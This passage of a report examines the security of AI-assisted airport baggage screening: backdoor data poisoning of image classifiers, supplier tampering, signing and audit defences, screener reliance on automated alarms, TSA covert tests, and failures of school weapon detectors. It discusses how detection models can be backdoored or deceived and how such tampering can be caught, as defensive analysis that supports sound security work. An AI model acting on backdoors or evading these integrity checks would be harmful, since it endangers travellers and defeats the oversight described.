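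Retraining may remove a backdoor that nobody has found. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that further training on a small amount of trusted data greatly weakened backdoors in a range of models, without knowledge of how the attacker had poisoned them. The TrojAI report warns that backdoors can survive retraining, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2020 result, since retraining a network for a new task may not change the parts that a backdoor uses. A supplier could reasonably retrain on clean images as a precaution, but would still have to examine the retrained model and have it recertified.

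### The examinations of 2014 and what followed

The public record on tampering with real screening equipment is old. In August 2014, researchers from three American universities reported weaknesses in the detection and software of a full-body scanner that US airports had stopped using the year before, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers find security flaws in backscatter X-ray scanners*. Earlier that year, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle reported that someone with supervisor access could misuse threat image projection, the training feature of baggage scanners, according to Security Magazine.

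The university team had informed the Department of Homeland Security and the manufacturer, Rapiscan, in May. It proposed procedural changes that would reduce the problems without eliminating them. Airports had stopped using the scanners because of privacy concerns, so the findings came too late to matter there, but jails and courthouses were taking over the old machines. RadSec's *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, the team's own summary, calls the study the first rigorous evaluation of such a scanner that was independent of manufacturers and government customers. The team wanted public, independent testing to replace or at least supplement secret testing.

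Rios and McCorkle took their findings to ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. Rapiscan had not answered a press inquiry when Dark Reading published *TSA Carry-On Baggage Scanners Easy To Hack* (2014). Rios had seen no evidence that the scanners were connected to the internet, which makes a remote attack less likely, but he thought a single malicious insider could do serious harm. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) canceled its contract for the baggage scanners because of a foreign-made part, not because of the security findings. Rios later examined scanners from three makers and told TechNewsWorld that proprietary libraries and settings could not fix the problems he found. He thought TSA's certification was not about cybersecurity.

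In DHS OIG (2016), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general came to a similar conclusion about the network that links TSA's screening equipment to its servers. The inspector general found that TSA had not classed this equipment as information technology, so its contracts contained no security requirements. Some machines ran operating systems that their makers no longer supported. TSA disconnected the equipment in August 2015, and it was still offline that December, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Report Finds Continued Security Deficiencies in TSA Management of IT*.

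During the 2016 audit, a TSA employee told auditors that system owners could no longer block required software patches, and the agency was working to include cybersecurity in its purchasing. A later audit, which HSToday summarises, found the recommendation on security requirements still unresolved. TSA officials said meeting it would take time, money and changes to contracts.

Two other findings by the inspector general's office are relevant to whether an installed machine still matches the approved one. Roth, then inspector general, told a Senate committee that TSA could not independently assess whether its explosives detection systems for checked bags were working to the correct detection standard. Defense Daily's *TSA Oversight Of Maintenance Of Airport Screening Equipment Inadequate, IG Says* reports weak supervision of maintenance on more than 9,000 machines. Maintenance staff need access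 to the equipment, so poor records of their work make tampering harder to rule out.

All this predates most APID software and is weak evidence about a scanner bought in 2026. At least the 2025 certification at Incheon involved the security agencies of both countries before any images were sent across the border.

### Protecting the data and the model

Manufacturers now claim much stronger protection, according to Bahic's article. Smiths Detection says it encrypts data in transit, restricts access, hardens the operating system and monitors it for intruders. Gilardoni says it divides duties between staff and gives each role its own access rights. Nuctech says it encrypts stored images, keeps audit logs and can put scanners on a separate part of the network. These measures make it harder to break into the computer, but they would not protect against a backdoor in a model that the supplier itself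 had installed.

Protection against that has to begin with the training data. A provenance record shows which scanner made each image and when, who labelled it, whether anyone merged a weapon into it, and who changed it later. Developers can also store a hash of each image, a short number computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the image. If a source turns out to be unreliable, the supplier can then identify every model trained on its images. PNNL (2021) describes similar record-keeping for US customs inspections. Over more than 18 years, the laboratory combined inspection data, officers' decisions, machine-learning analysis and service requests, and preserved their provenance and integrity to the standard law enforcement needs.

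A label can be false even when its recorded history shows nothing wrong, so someone other than the original labeller should also review a random sample of images. If a share α of the images is poisoned and the reviewer recognises every poisoned image they see, they will find at least one in a sample of *n* with probability 1 − (1 − α)^*n*. A sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one if 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, but the same chance requires about 3,000 if only 0.1 per cent are. The reviewer may miss subtle poisoning that leaves the labels correct.

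Digital signatures protect the model after training. The supplier computes a hash of the complete package, including the alarm threshold and other settings, and signs the hash with a secret key. The scanner checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects a package that has changed. An authority could add a second signature after certification, so that the supplier could not release an update alone. The scanner should also refuse to return to an older version without approval, because that version's signature remains valid even if the version has a known weakness.

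A signature proves where a package came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model was sound when the supplier signed it. Nuctech says it can respond to new threats within weeks. That speed is valuable, but it leaves little time for anyone else to examine each model.

Separating duties makes a single insider less dangerous. The person who chooses the training data should not approve the model, and the person who installs an update should not verify it. For threat image projection, a second person should authorise changes to the image library and review the record of its use. Separation offers little protection if the two people conspire or share passwords to save time.

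### Checking the equipment in use

Keeping scanners off the internet and separate from the airport's other systems prevents many remote attacks. But a fully isolated scanner cannot receive patches centrally or send out its logs for monitoring, so staff have to visit each machine, and every visit is another opportunity for error or tampering. A separate network that accepts only signed updates from a designated server is often a better compromise. Remote baggage screening cannot use full isolation because it has to send images to another location.

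Inspectors can compare a hash of the installed software with that of the certified version. A compromised computer might report the expected hash, so the measurement should come from a separate security chip or from equipment that the inspector brings. Inspectors can also compare how the installed software and a trusted copy behave. Nearly all the suppliers in CASRA's survey had built an emulator, a program that runs the detector on recorded images without a scanner. An inspector could give both copies the same images and investigate any alarm that differed. This would reveal an altered model or threshold if the images included cases that the change affected, but it would not reveal a backdoor that the certified copy also contains.

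Recorded images bypass the scanner's detectors, so an airport also needs real test bags, which check everything from the X-ray beam to the alarm that reaches the staff. If the approved system always finds the test items, and tampering or a malfunction suppresses a share *f* of alarms at random, the chance that *n* test bags reveal the problem is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. One bag is enough if every alarm has stopped, but if only one in ten has, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes 29 bags. A fault that appears only with a particular trigger could pass these tests indefinitely.

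When a check does fail, investigators need a log they can trust. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it:

*h*_n = H(*h*_(n−1), *e*_n)

Here *e*_n is the new entry and H is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so the alteration can be detected. An intruder who controlled the whole computer could recalculate all the hashes, so the airport should copy the latest one to a separate system every few minutes. Each entry should identify the image, the result, the software version and settings, and any projected training image, with separate entries for logins and maintenance. At an alarm-only checkpoint, the log must also cover bags that raised no alarm, because investigators will want those images after a missed threat.

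## Experiments on screeners who work with automated alarms

Experiments suggest that a screener's chance of noticing an item the software missed depends mainly on how easy the item is to recognise. Professional screeners found most of the easily recognised bombs that simulated software had missed, but fewer than half of those that were hard to recognise. They also dismissed many correct alarms.

In the experiments reviewed here, researchers chose which items the simulated software would miss. None of the experiments tested screeners with software that someone had deliberately deceived. Adrian Schwaninger, the chairman of CASRA, which sells training software for screeners, is an author of nearly all the experiments with professional screeners. David Huegli (also spelled Hügli) led several of them. Other research groups have mostly tested students and other novices.

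### Rare threats and doubtful alarms

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an example Carnegie Mellon University described in 2013, people had to notice threatening events. Their error rate fell to 25 per cent when they saw 25 events in the same time rather than fewer. Most of the events they missed were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

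Researchers try to separate people's reluctance to report rare targets from their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones with the measure

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of bags with a target that the screener rejects, *F* is the share of harmless bags rejected, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A screener who rejects 84 per cent of the bags with a target and 16 per cent of the harmless ones has a *d*′ of 2. If that screener becomes more reluctant to report a target, the two shares might fall to 50 and 2.3 per cent. *d*′ would still be 2, but half the targets would get through.

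Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) note that studies which varied how often targets appeared support a related measure over *d*′. Comparisons of *d*′ are therefore safest between groups that saw the same share of targets.

Rarity also makes alarms hard to believe. If a share *p* of bags contains a threat, and the software has a detection rate *D* and a false alarm rate *F*, the share of alarms that are genuine is

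*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The earlier invented example has one threat in 10,000 bags, a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are genuine, or 0.18 per cent, so a screener who dismissed every alarm would be right about more than 99.8 per cent of them. Of the 949,915 bags that raise no alarm, only ten contain a threat, or about one in 95,000.

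Making the alarms credible through better software would be difficult. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the software could falsely flag only about one in 11,000 harmless bags.

Researchers call acting on an alarm compliance, and measure it as the share of images with an alarm that the screener rejects. They call accepting the absence of an alarm reliance, and measure it as the share of images without an alarm that the screener clears. Screeners who have seen many false alarms may start to dismiss true ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Screeners who rely too much on the software miss threats that it fails to flag.

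### What screeners do after an alarm

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated checkpoint. The screeners looked for guns, knives and explosives in images showing each bag from two sides. A simulated explosives detection system (EDS) put red frames around suspicious areas, and the screeners decided whether to reject the bag.

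The experiment compared three versions of the EDS, which CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes in detail. The first had a detection rate of 86 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, like many machines of the time. The second was set to raise fewer alarms, with rates of 60 and 5 per cent. The third represented a system switched on for only a quarter of bags, with rates of 21 and 5 per cent.

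Screeners acted on alarms roughly as often as the alarms were right. When about 30 per cent of alarms were genuine, as in the first and last versions, screeners complied with 28 and 32 per cent of alarms. When about half were genuine, they complied with 48 per cent. With the 86 per cent system, they ignored about half of the true alarms for explosives that were hard to recognise. *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2019) had already suggested that screeners match probabilities in this way, especially for difficult targets.

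Matching probabilities is a poor strategy when missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. But the screeners acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. Those using the 20 per cent system cleared most of its false alarms, so they sent about as many harmless bags to search as the other groups did. Letting screeners judge alarms on the screen shortens airport queues, but they miss some explosives as a result.

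CASRA recommends that staff send every bag with an alarm to secondary search if fewer than half the alarms are genuine, which is practically always the case at a real checkpoint. It considers this feasible without extra staff if the software raises alarms on about 5 per cent of bags. Older machines exceeded that rate, but CT systems may achieve it.

Explaining the software's weaknesses to its users seems to be less effective. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested 120 psychology students with a simulated aid for finding guns and knives. Half received an explanation of why the aid sometimes marked harmless objects. These students took longer to respond than the others and did not detect more weapons. Professionals might make better use of the explanation, but an airport should not assume so.

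An alarm can also draw attention away from something else in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners (115 in the paper's highlights) and analysed the results of 99. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to inspect each of 534 images, 24 per cent of which contained a bomb, gun or knife. A simulated explosives detection system marked 75 per cent of the bombs and raised 32 false alarms.

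The groups differed only in where those false alarms appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags. Another saw them only on bags that contained a gun or knife, but the alarms marked the wrong part of the image. A third group saw 16 of each kind. Both groups that saw misplaced alarms missed more knives than the first group, by about 8 percentage points. The results for guns were less consistent.

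The effect size was fairly small. The type of false alarm had a partial eta squared of 0.05 for guns and knives together. This measure is the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, and researchers conventionally call 0.01 small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Huegli and colleagues point out that missing eight more knives in every 100 would still matter at a checkpoint.

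The mixed group saw half as many misplaced alarms as the group that saw only those, but was about equally bad at finding the knives, so distraction by the red frame cannot be the whole explanation. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only misplaced alarms learned to look for something else whenever an alarm was wrong, while the mixed group could not predict what a wrong alarm meant. Screeners at real checkpoints face conditions like the mixed group's, except that misplaced alarms are much rarer.

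CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) advises airports to tell screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. The paper itself recommends that staff search every bag with an alarm, while screeners continue to view the images. A thorough hand search covers the whole bag, regardless of where the software drew the frame.

Experience also affects how useful the alarms are. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* studied screeners at two international airports and found that those with less than a year in the job benefited substantially from an EDS. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the software helped them only with one less recognisable kind of target. An airport with many new staff therefore has more to gain from the software but fewer people who could notice its mistakes.

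### What screeners do when there is no alarm

The main evidence that people fail to catch the software's misses is the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, which tested 100 screeners and analysed data from 98. One group screened relatively easy images without software, another screened similar images with a simulated EDS, and a third used the same EDS on harder, more crowded images. All the explosives were difficult to recognise.

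When the software raised no alarm, screeners missed 60 per cent of the explosives in the easier images and 82 per cent in the harder ones. This difference was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.18. Screeners also dismissed 42 per cent of the true alarms in the easier images and 54 per cent in the harder ones.

Huegli and colleagues conclude that the screeners relied too much on the software. That may be partly right, but the screeners might have missed many of the same items without it. Together, the published rates imply that screeners with the EDS found about 54 per cent of all explosives in the easier images. The group without software found fewer, so it missed more than about 46 per cent. Each screener also saw only four explosives that did not trigger an alarm. If those four were harder to spot than the other twelve, the screeners would appear to rely too much on the software even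 if they had ignored it.

The 2025 experiment gives a much better result for bombs that trained people can recognise. The screeners found 90 to 93 per cent of them, depending on the group, although the software marked only 75 per cent. Even if the screeners accepted every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the unmarked bombs. This estimate is based on 16 unmarked bombs per screener instead of four.

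The results of Hügli and colleagues' 2020 experiment are consistent with this. Screeners found between 79 and 88 per cent of recognisable bombs with each version of the EDS, including the one that marked only 21 per cent of them. With that version, they must have found at least 73 per cent of the recognisable bombs it did not mark. However, people who work with software that misses most bombs have little reason to rely on it.

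The results most likely differ because the items were harder to recognise in some experiments than in others. If an attack makes the software miss a weapon that people can still recognise easily, a screener who keeps searching has a good chance of seeing it. Viewing the image helps much less when the item is also hard for people to recognise. Detection rates at a checkpoint would probably be lower than in any of these experiments, because explosives were in about 4 to 12 per cent of the images in the 2022 and 2025 tests but are almost never present in real bags.

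Results for explosives may not apply to automated prohibited items detection (APID) software. A screener using an explosives detection system (EDS) knows that it does not detect guns and knives, so the lack of an alarm is no evidence that a bag is free of them. Once APID software covers those items too, the screener has a reason to stop looking for them.

The closest published experiment, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. Half of each group had an aid that marked guns and knives in greyscale images. The aid improved the students' detection sensitivity (*d*′) from 1.15 to 1.49 but made almost no difference to the screeners, who scored 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. When the aid reported no target, screeners accepted this 96 per cent of the time. The aid was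 always right in those cases, so the experiment could not measure the harm from relying on it. Chavaillaz and colleagues call for a test in which the aid misses items.

CASRA has since run such an experiment with APID software and eye-tracking. The experiment tests how much a correct alarm improves detection, whether a missed threat has a negative effect, and whether screeners concentrate less with the software than without it. CASRA promised to share the results after analysing the data, but neither its December 2025 newsletter nor its *Science & Security Issue 35* (July 2026) reports any, so the number of participants and the size of any effect remain unknown.

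Eye-tracking could explain why a screener misses an item. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* distinguishes people who never look at a target from those who look at it without recognising it. If relying on the software makes screeners end their search early, an airport could require a minimum search or change how the software displays its results. If screeners look at the item but don't recognise it, they need better training or clearer images.

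Airports cannot find out how much screeners rely on the EDS just by asking them. In the 2022 experiment, screeners' ratings of their trust in the EDS did not correlate significantly with how often they followed it.

### Viewing every image or only the alarms

The table uses the 2022 results to compare different ways of working. This assumes that a physical search always finds the explosive and that screeners behave as they did in the experiment.

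| After an alarm | Images without an alarm | Explosives stopped, easier images | Explosives stopped, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screener judges it on screen | A screener views them | 54% | 39% |
| A screener judges it on screen | Nobody views them | 44% | 35% |
| Staff search the bag | Nobody views them | 75% | 75% |
| Staff search the bag | A screener views them | 85% | 80% |

For these difficult explosives, searching every bag with an alarm improves detection far more than viewing the images without alarms. An airport that searched after every alarm and viewed no other images would stop more explosives than one that viewed every image but let screeners dismiss alarms. This is the strongest experimental evidence for alarm-only viewing, though the result depends as much on the searches as on the viewing. Viewing images without alarms also led screeners to reject 9 per cent of the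 harmless easier images and 3 per cent of the harmless harder ones.

The results of the 2025 experiment support having screeners view every image. Screeners in the experiment found at least 90 per cent of the bombs, whereas viewing only the images that the same software flagged could have stopped at most 75 per cent. Newer software should detect more, which would narrow the gap. If it marked 95 per cent of items and screeners found 60 per cent of the rest, viewing every image would add only 3 percentage points in ordinary traffic.

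Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, also found that people add less as the software improves. Zhou analysed data from 18 graduate students in a simulation of subway screening. They had nine seconds for each image, and 30 per cent of the images contained a prohibited item. The students were divided into groups whose software was right for 70, 80 or 90 per cent of images. With a simple "danger" or "safe" message, their *d*′ exceeded the software's by about 70, 41 and 11 per cent respectively.

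Another version of the software also gave two less certain messages, "warning" and "possible safe". In the 90 per cent group, students who saw these had a *d*′ of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone. The software's accuracy strongly affected which kind of message worked better, with a partial eta squared of 0.48, but each group had only six students, none of them professional screeners. The result is a reason to test new alarm displays before using them, but it is not enough to choose one.

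Zhou also included a version that hid the images the software judged safe, which is close to alarm-only viewing. Students had little faith in it when the software was 70 per cent accurate, but rated it highest at 90 per cent. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. Zhou did not compare detection in this version with the others, so the ratings show only what the students would accept.

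Alarm-only viewing might still make people better at judging alarms. In the invented example, the share of viewed images that contain a threat would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 556, which could slightly reduce the low-prevalence effect. The extra time for each image might also help. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found that 45 novices detected more weapons with ten seconds per image than with five. However, the novices had to uncover each image piece by piece with a mouse, and an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time made their overall performance worse.

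Alarm-only viewing might also reduce fatigue by giving screeners less work. European rules require screeners to stop viewing images after 20 minutes, although Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, say that this limit has no clear empirical basis. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, cite earlier studies suggesting that session length and the amount of work both affect performance. An airport would lose this benefit if it used alarm-only viewing to give each screener more lanes.

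Hold baggage screeners mostly inspect bags that have raised an alarm. CASRA reports an experiment in which 51 of these screeners inspected 256 images, half of which contained a bomb. One group could rotate and slice three-dimensional images, while the other saw the same bags from two fixed angles. The first group detected bombs substantially better and did not reject significantly more harmless bags, although none of the participants had used three-dimensional images in their regular work. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) adds that a fixed procedure for judging alarms could improve detection further. These results are encouraging for bags that raise an alarm, but they do not measure how many bombs raise none.

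Deliberate deception strengthens the case for viewing every image, because screeners who see only the images that raise an alarm will miss every bag whose alarm an attack has prevented. If they viewed those images too, they might find from about a fifth of the items, as with the harder images in 2022, to well over half, as with the recognisable bombs in 2025. These figures are a rough guide, because an attack might also change how the bag looks to people.

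Researchers could directly measure how relying on detection software affects screeners by showing them images from laboratory attacks that had already defeated a real detector. One group should work without software and another with software that raises no alarm for those items. Comparing the groups would separate that effect from the difficulty of the images. The images should also include items that the same detector missed without an attack, and at least some sessions should contain very few targets.

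### Threat image projection, random review and second readings

Threat image projection (TIP) makes targets more common, which gives screeners more reason to take alarms seriously. If TIP raised the share of images with a target to 2 per cent, and the software marked projected items as reliably as real ones, about 27 per cent of alarms would be correct, compared with 0.18 per cent without TIP. This assumes the same detection and false alarm rates as before. However, screeners would soon learn that nearly all the correct alarms were tests.

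That difference matters if screeners can recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 34 per cent contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario. The share was 65 per cent for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8 per cent for items projected onto a bag. Screeners may learn to look for these artefacts instead of weapons, so airports should remove the least convincing images.

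Screeners at that airport found 88 per cent of projected items, which shows that people can maintain a high score during real work. They would not necessarily find 88 per cent of real threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* found that some projections were unrealistically easy, and *Research on the Use of Eye-Tracking in Marking Prohibited Items* (2025) reports a more general problem with judging screeners by their hit rate.

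There is also less evidence that TIP improves detection than that TIP can measure it. Maguire and Dunn wrote an early US plan to test whether TIP improved and maintained the detection of bombs in hold baggage. The 2022 study of realism still says only that feedback from TIP could improve detection.

TIP could be more useful when software has been deceived if airports projected some items without an alarm frame. Airports could then measure how often screeners find items that the software has not marked, and screeners would learn that they cannot always rely on the absence of an alarm. At an alarm-only checkpoint, the airport would have to send these test images to a screener in a separate review.

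A random review of cleared images needs such tests as well. In the invented example, only one cleared bag in 95,000 contains a threat, so the low-prevalence effect would be even stronger for reviewers than for ordinary screeners. Reviewers might also trust the software if they knew it had cleared every image. An airport can reduce both problems by hiding the software's result and mixing the cleared images with test images and images that raised an alarm. Reviewers' results on the tests would also help the airport interpret a review that finds nothing.

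A second screener who independently views the same image may catch an item that the first one missed. In the 2022 experiment, screeners found 40 per cent of the unmarked explosives in the easier images and 18 per cent in the harder ones. If two screeners made independent errors, at least one of them would find 64 and 33 per cent respectively. But at least one of them would also reject more of the harmless images without an alarm, about 17 per cent instead of 9 for the easier images and about 6 per cent instead of 3 for the harder ones.

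The real gain would probably be smaller, because the same items tend to be difficult for everyone. The second screener should not see the first one's decision or the software's result, since either could influence the second reading. Screeners already consult each other informally. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2024) describes a study of 39 screeners at work in an Australian airport, who asked colleagues for help in deciding whether an object was a threat. This helps with doubtful objects, but not with items the screener has not noticed.

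## Covert tests and recorded failures of working systems

The best-documented failures of working screening systems come from covert tests at US airports and from weapon detectors in American schools. No one is known to have attacked the machine-learning software in any of these cases. Such attacks may still have happened elsewhere, and one that works on a commercial scanner in a laboratory, as in *X-Adv*, might also work at a checkpoint.

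Finding no recorded attacks on screening software, even after a thorough search, would be weak evidence that none had happened, because a successful attack leaves few traces. The software raises no alarm, and the bag goes back to its owner. If staff later find the prohibited item in a random bag check, they will probably record it as an ordinary find, and only someone who studied the stored image would learn that the software had been deceived. An agency that discovered an attack would also have good reason to keep it secret.

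If each attack had a 2 per cent chance of becoming publicly known (an invented figure), the chance that none of 20 attacks became known would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. A public record with no cases would therefore be only about 1.5 times as likely if there had been no attacks as if there had been 20. The lack of cases is stronger evidence against attacks that end in violence, since investigators would then want to know how the weapon got through.

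### The covert tests of 2015 and 2017

Covert tests can measure how often screening misses a threat because the testers know what they carried. In 2015, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general got weapons and simulated bombs into secure areas of airports in 95 per cent of attempts, according to techyes' *TSA screening ineffective homeland security report 2015* (2015). In a statement to Congress reproduced on the same page, John Roth, then the inspector general, blamed "failures in the technology, failures in TSA procedures, and human error". Roth told a House subcommittee that TSA's own covert tests had shown similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

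The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. International Airport Review reported that a source had told ABC News the failure rate was around 80 per cent. In a statement quoted by Good Morning America, TSA said it agreed with the findings and was taking steps to improve screening.

The two percentages are poor evidence of the modest improvement they appear to show, because the official results are classified and the public doesn't know whether the tests were equally difficult. Both tests also predate the general use of APID software at checkpoints, so they don't measure how well that software works.

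By June 2019 the inspector general's office had carried out four covert tests in five years, covering checked baggage, checkpoints and access to restricted parts of airports. DHS OIG's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) describes "persistent and troubling problems" and again reports that TSA's internal tests agreed with the inspectors' findings, which suggests the testing was sound.

### What a covert test measures

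Roth told Congress that his auditors had tested "the system as a whole" and had not set out to test its separate parts. This is the right way to find out whether a weapon would get through, but makes it hard to tell why one did.

The share of prohibited items that a checkpoint stops depends on the software's detection rate, what staff do after an alarm and what they notice without one. A covert test measures only that share. If it is 20 per cent, the software might detect only 20 per cent of the items, with staff who act on every alarm and notice nothing else. Or the software might detect 90 per cent, with staff who stop only one bag in five regardless of alarms. Better software would help a great deal at the first checkpoint but not at all at the second.

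Testers would have to record whether the software raised an alarm for each test item and what the staff did next to separate the three. The most detailed public account of the data TSA has collected is *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. One TSA office, Inspection, examined every aspect of screening. Its testers might note the make of the X-ray machine and whether the screener stopped the belt to look at the bag.

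A second office, Security Operations, tested only how well screeners followed procedures. Its testers had to attribute every failure to a screener's lack of knowledge, lack of skill or failure to treat a step as important. None of these categories covers equipment, so a tester would have had to blame the screener even if software had failed to mark an item. Testers also told GAO that they chose one particular cause by default once they had ruled out the other two. TSA clarified the definitions in 2020 but kept the three categories.

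The detection rates were also doubtful. GAO analysed about 12,000 Security Operations tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. TSA staff at the airport being tested ran some of them, and teams from headquarters ran the others. For checkpoints, the airport staff reported higher detection rates than the headquarters teams in all three six-month periods, each time by more than TSA allowed. The two groups' results for checked baggage agreed well enough.

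The most likely explanation is that screeners knew when their colleagues were testing them. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener told the auditors that staff often recognised a test because the testers kept using the same bag. Screeners passed every airport-run test the auditors watched, but failed many of the headquarters tests. In addition, about 80 airport teams prepared their own tests, so some were probably easier than others.

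Even perfectly secret tests would give little information about a single airport. The 3,600 tests average about eight for each of the roughly 440 commercial airports. An airport that passed all eight could still have a true miss rate as high as 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

A covert test measures how well screening software resists deception only if the testers try to deceive it. TSA keeps its test scenarios secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers have ever tried.

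### What TSA does with the results

In 2015, TSA set up a central process for fixing known security weaknesses. Inspection submitted nine vulnerabilities to it, three of them directly related to checkpoint or checked baggage screening. By September 2018, TSA had resolved none of them through the process, though it had closed one because an office had separately changed its policy. Three had waited between four and seven months for TSA to decide which office was responsible. GAO told Congress that TSA had still closed none of the nine through the process by June 2019.

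Some test results led to changes. In 2016, after an analysis of covert tests, Security Operations tried new procedures meant to give screeners clearer X-ray images. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA introduced the procedures nationwide. GAO does not report how much detection improved.

TSA accepted all nine of the auditors' recommendations, and GAO has since recorded each as implemented. Under the revised rules, a committee must assign responsibility for a vulnerability within 60 days, and senior officials are told when work falls behind. TSA also stopped relying on the airports' results for national figures. In March 2020 it began Index Testing, in which specially trained teams use standardised items at a sample of airports chosen to represent the country. This should make it possible to track detection rates over time. The auditors' verdict covers only procedures, so it does not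 establish that TSA has fixed the nine weaknesses or that screeners now find more weapons.

According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a central finding from a later covert test as top secret in September 2025 and restricted it to 13 people. None of TSA's leaders were among them, so the agency that had to fix the problem could not properly discuss it with the inspectors. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, issued the final report on 1 November. Federal law and department policy gave TSA 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do. By March 2026 it had not answered, and the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved".

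Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had testified that all the recommendations were already in place, but Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth argued in a letter that the missed deadline broke federal law, according to a CBS report carried by WTOP. The department disputes the inspector general's conclusions (IBTimes UK). Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing in November 2026 that the agency had never put travellers at risk (Price, Fox News).

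Nobody outside government can judge the security dispute, because the test results are secret. The delay is much better established because it is documented in the inspector general's own letters. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the finding concerned software for reading bag images. But if a covert test did reveal a way to deceive such software, the same restrictions could keep the warning from the people who maintain it.

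Inspectors have also criticised the equipment and the computer systems behind it. In an audit summarised by HSToday, the inspector general's office warned that TSA might spend more than $700 million on CT scanners that never fully met its needs. *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, October 2026) reported that the office had found weaknesses an attacker could use to compromise TSA networks. These weaknesses are not evidence that anyone has broken in.

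### Evolv and its claims about weapons detection

Schools publish more about their screening failures than airports do, partly because parents, journalists and courts ask about them. The best-known case about marketing claims involves Evolv, a Massachusetts company whose Express scanners check people as they walk into schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), schools account for half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 schools in 40 states have the scanners.

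Evolv had advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work more accurately than metal detectors and save 70 per cent on staff. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that these claims were deceptive. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the alleged failures included failing to detect a knife that a student later used in a stabbing at school, and many false alarms for harmless items.

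Evolv had long insisted in public that it sold a "weapons detection" system, not a metal detector, according to the complaint, which is quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group. The company settled, so no trial tested the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), dated 5 December, records the terms both sides accepted. It bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms or its use of AI, and requires the company to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

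The commissioners agreed on the main point. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first count as an accusation of "false and unsubstantiated claims" about effectiveness. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) supports the complaint but objects to one part of the order.

The FTC case gives good reason to distrust a supplier's own account of its product, but it doesn't provide a detection rate, because a claim can be unsubstantiated even if nobody has measured how wrong it is. The FTC also didn't allege that anyone had attacked the software. A scanner that misses a knife in normal use has made an ordinary detection error, however serious the result.

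Baltimore's city schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating the company, according to Government Technology. The district signed too late to be able to cancel under the FTC settlement.

### Two failures of camera software in 2025

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that looks for guns in images from a school's existing security cameras, whereas Evolv's scanners examine people at an entrance. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that when the software's estimate of a threat passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff review the alert before sending it to the school. Omnilert says it designed the product to identify visible guns before anyone fires a shot.

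On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School, near Nashville, killed another student and wounded a second before killing himself. The school district had signed a two-year, $1 million contract with Omnilert in 2023, but the company's software raised no alarm for his gun. Musa reported for CNN that district officials said he was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the weapon was not visible. Fraser told Gizmodo that this was not a case of the software failing to recognise a firearm. The software did detect police officers' guns when they arrived.

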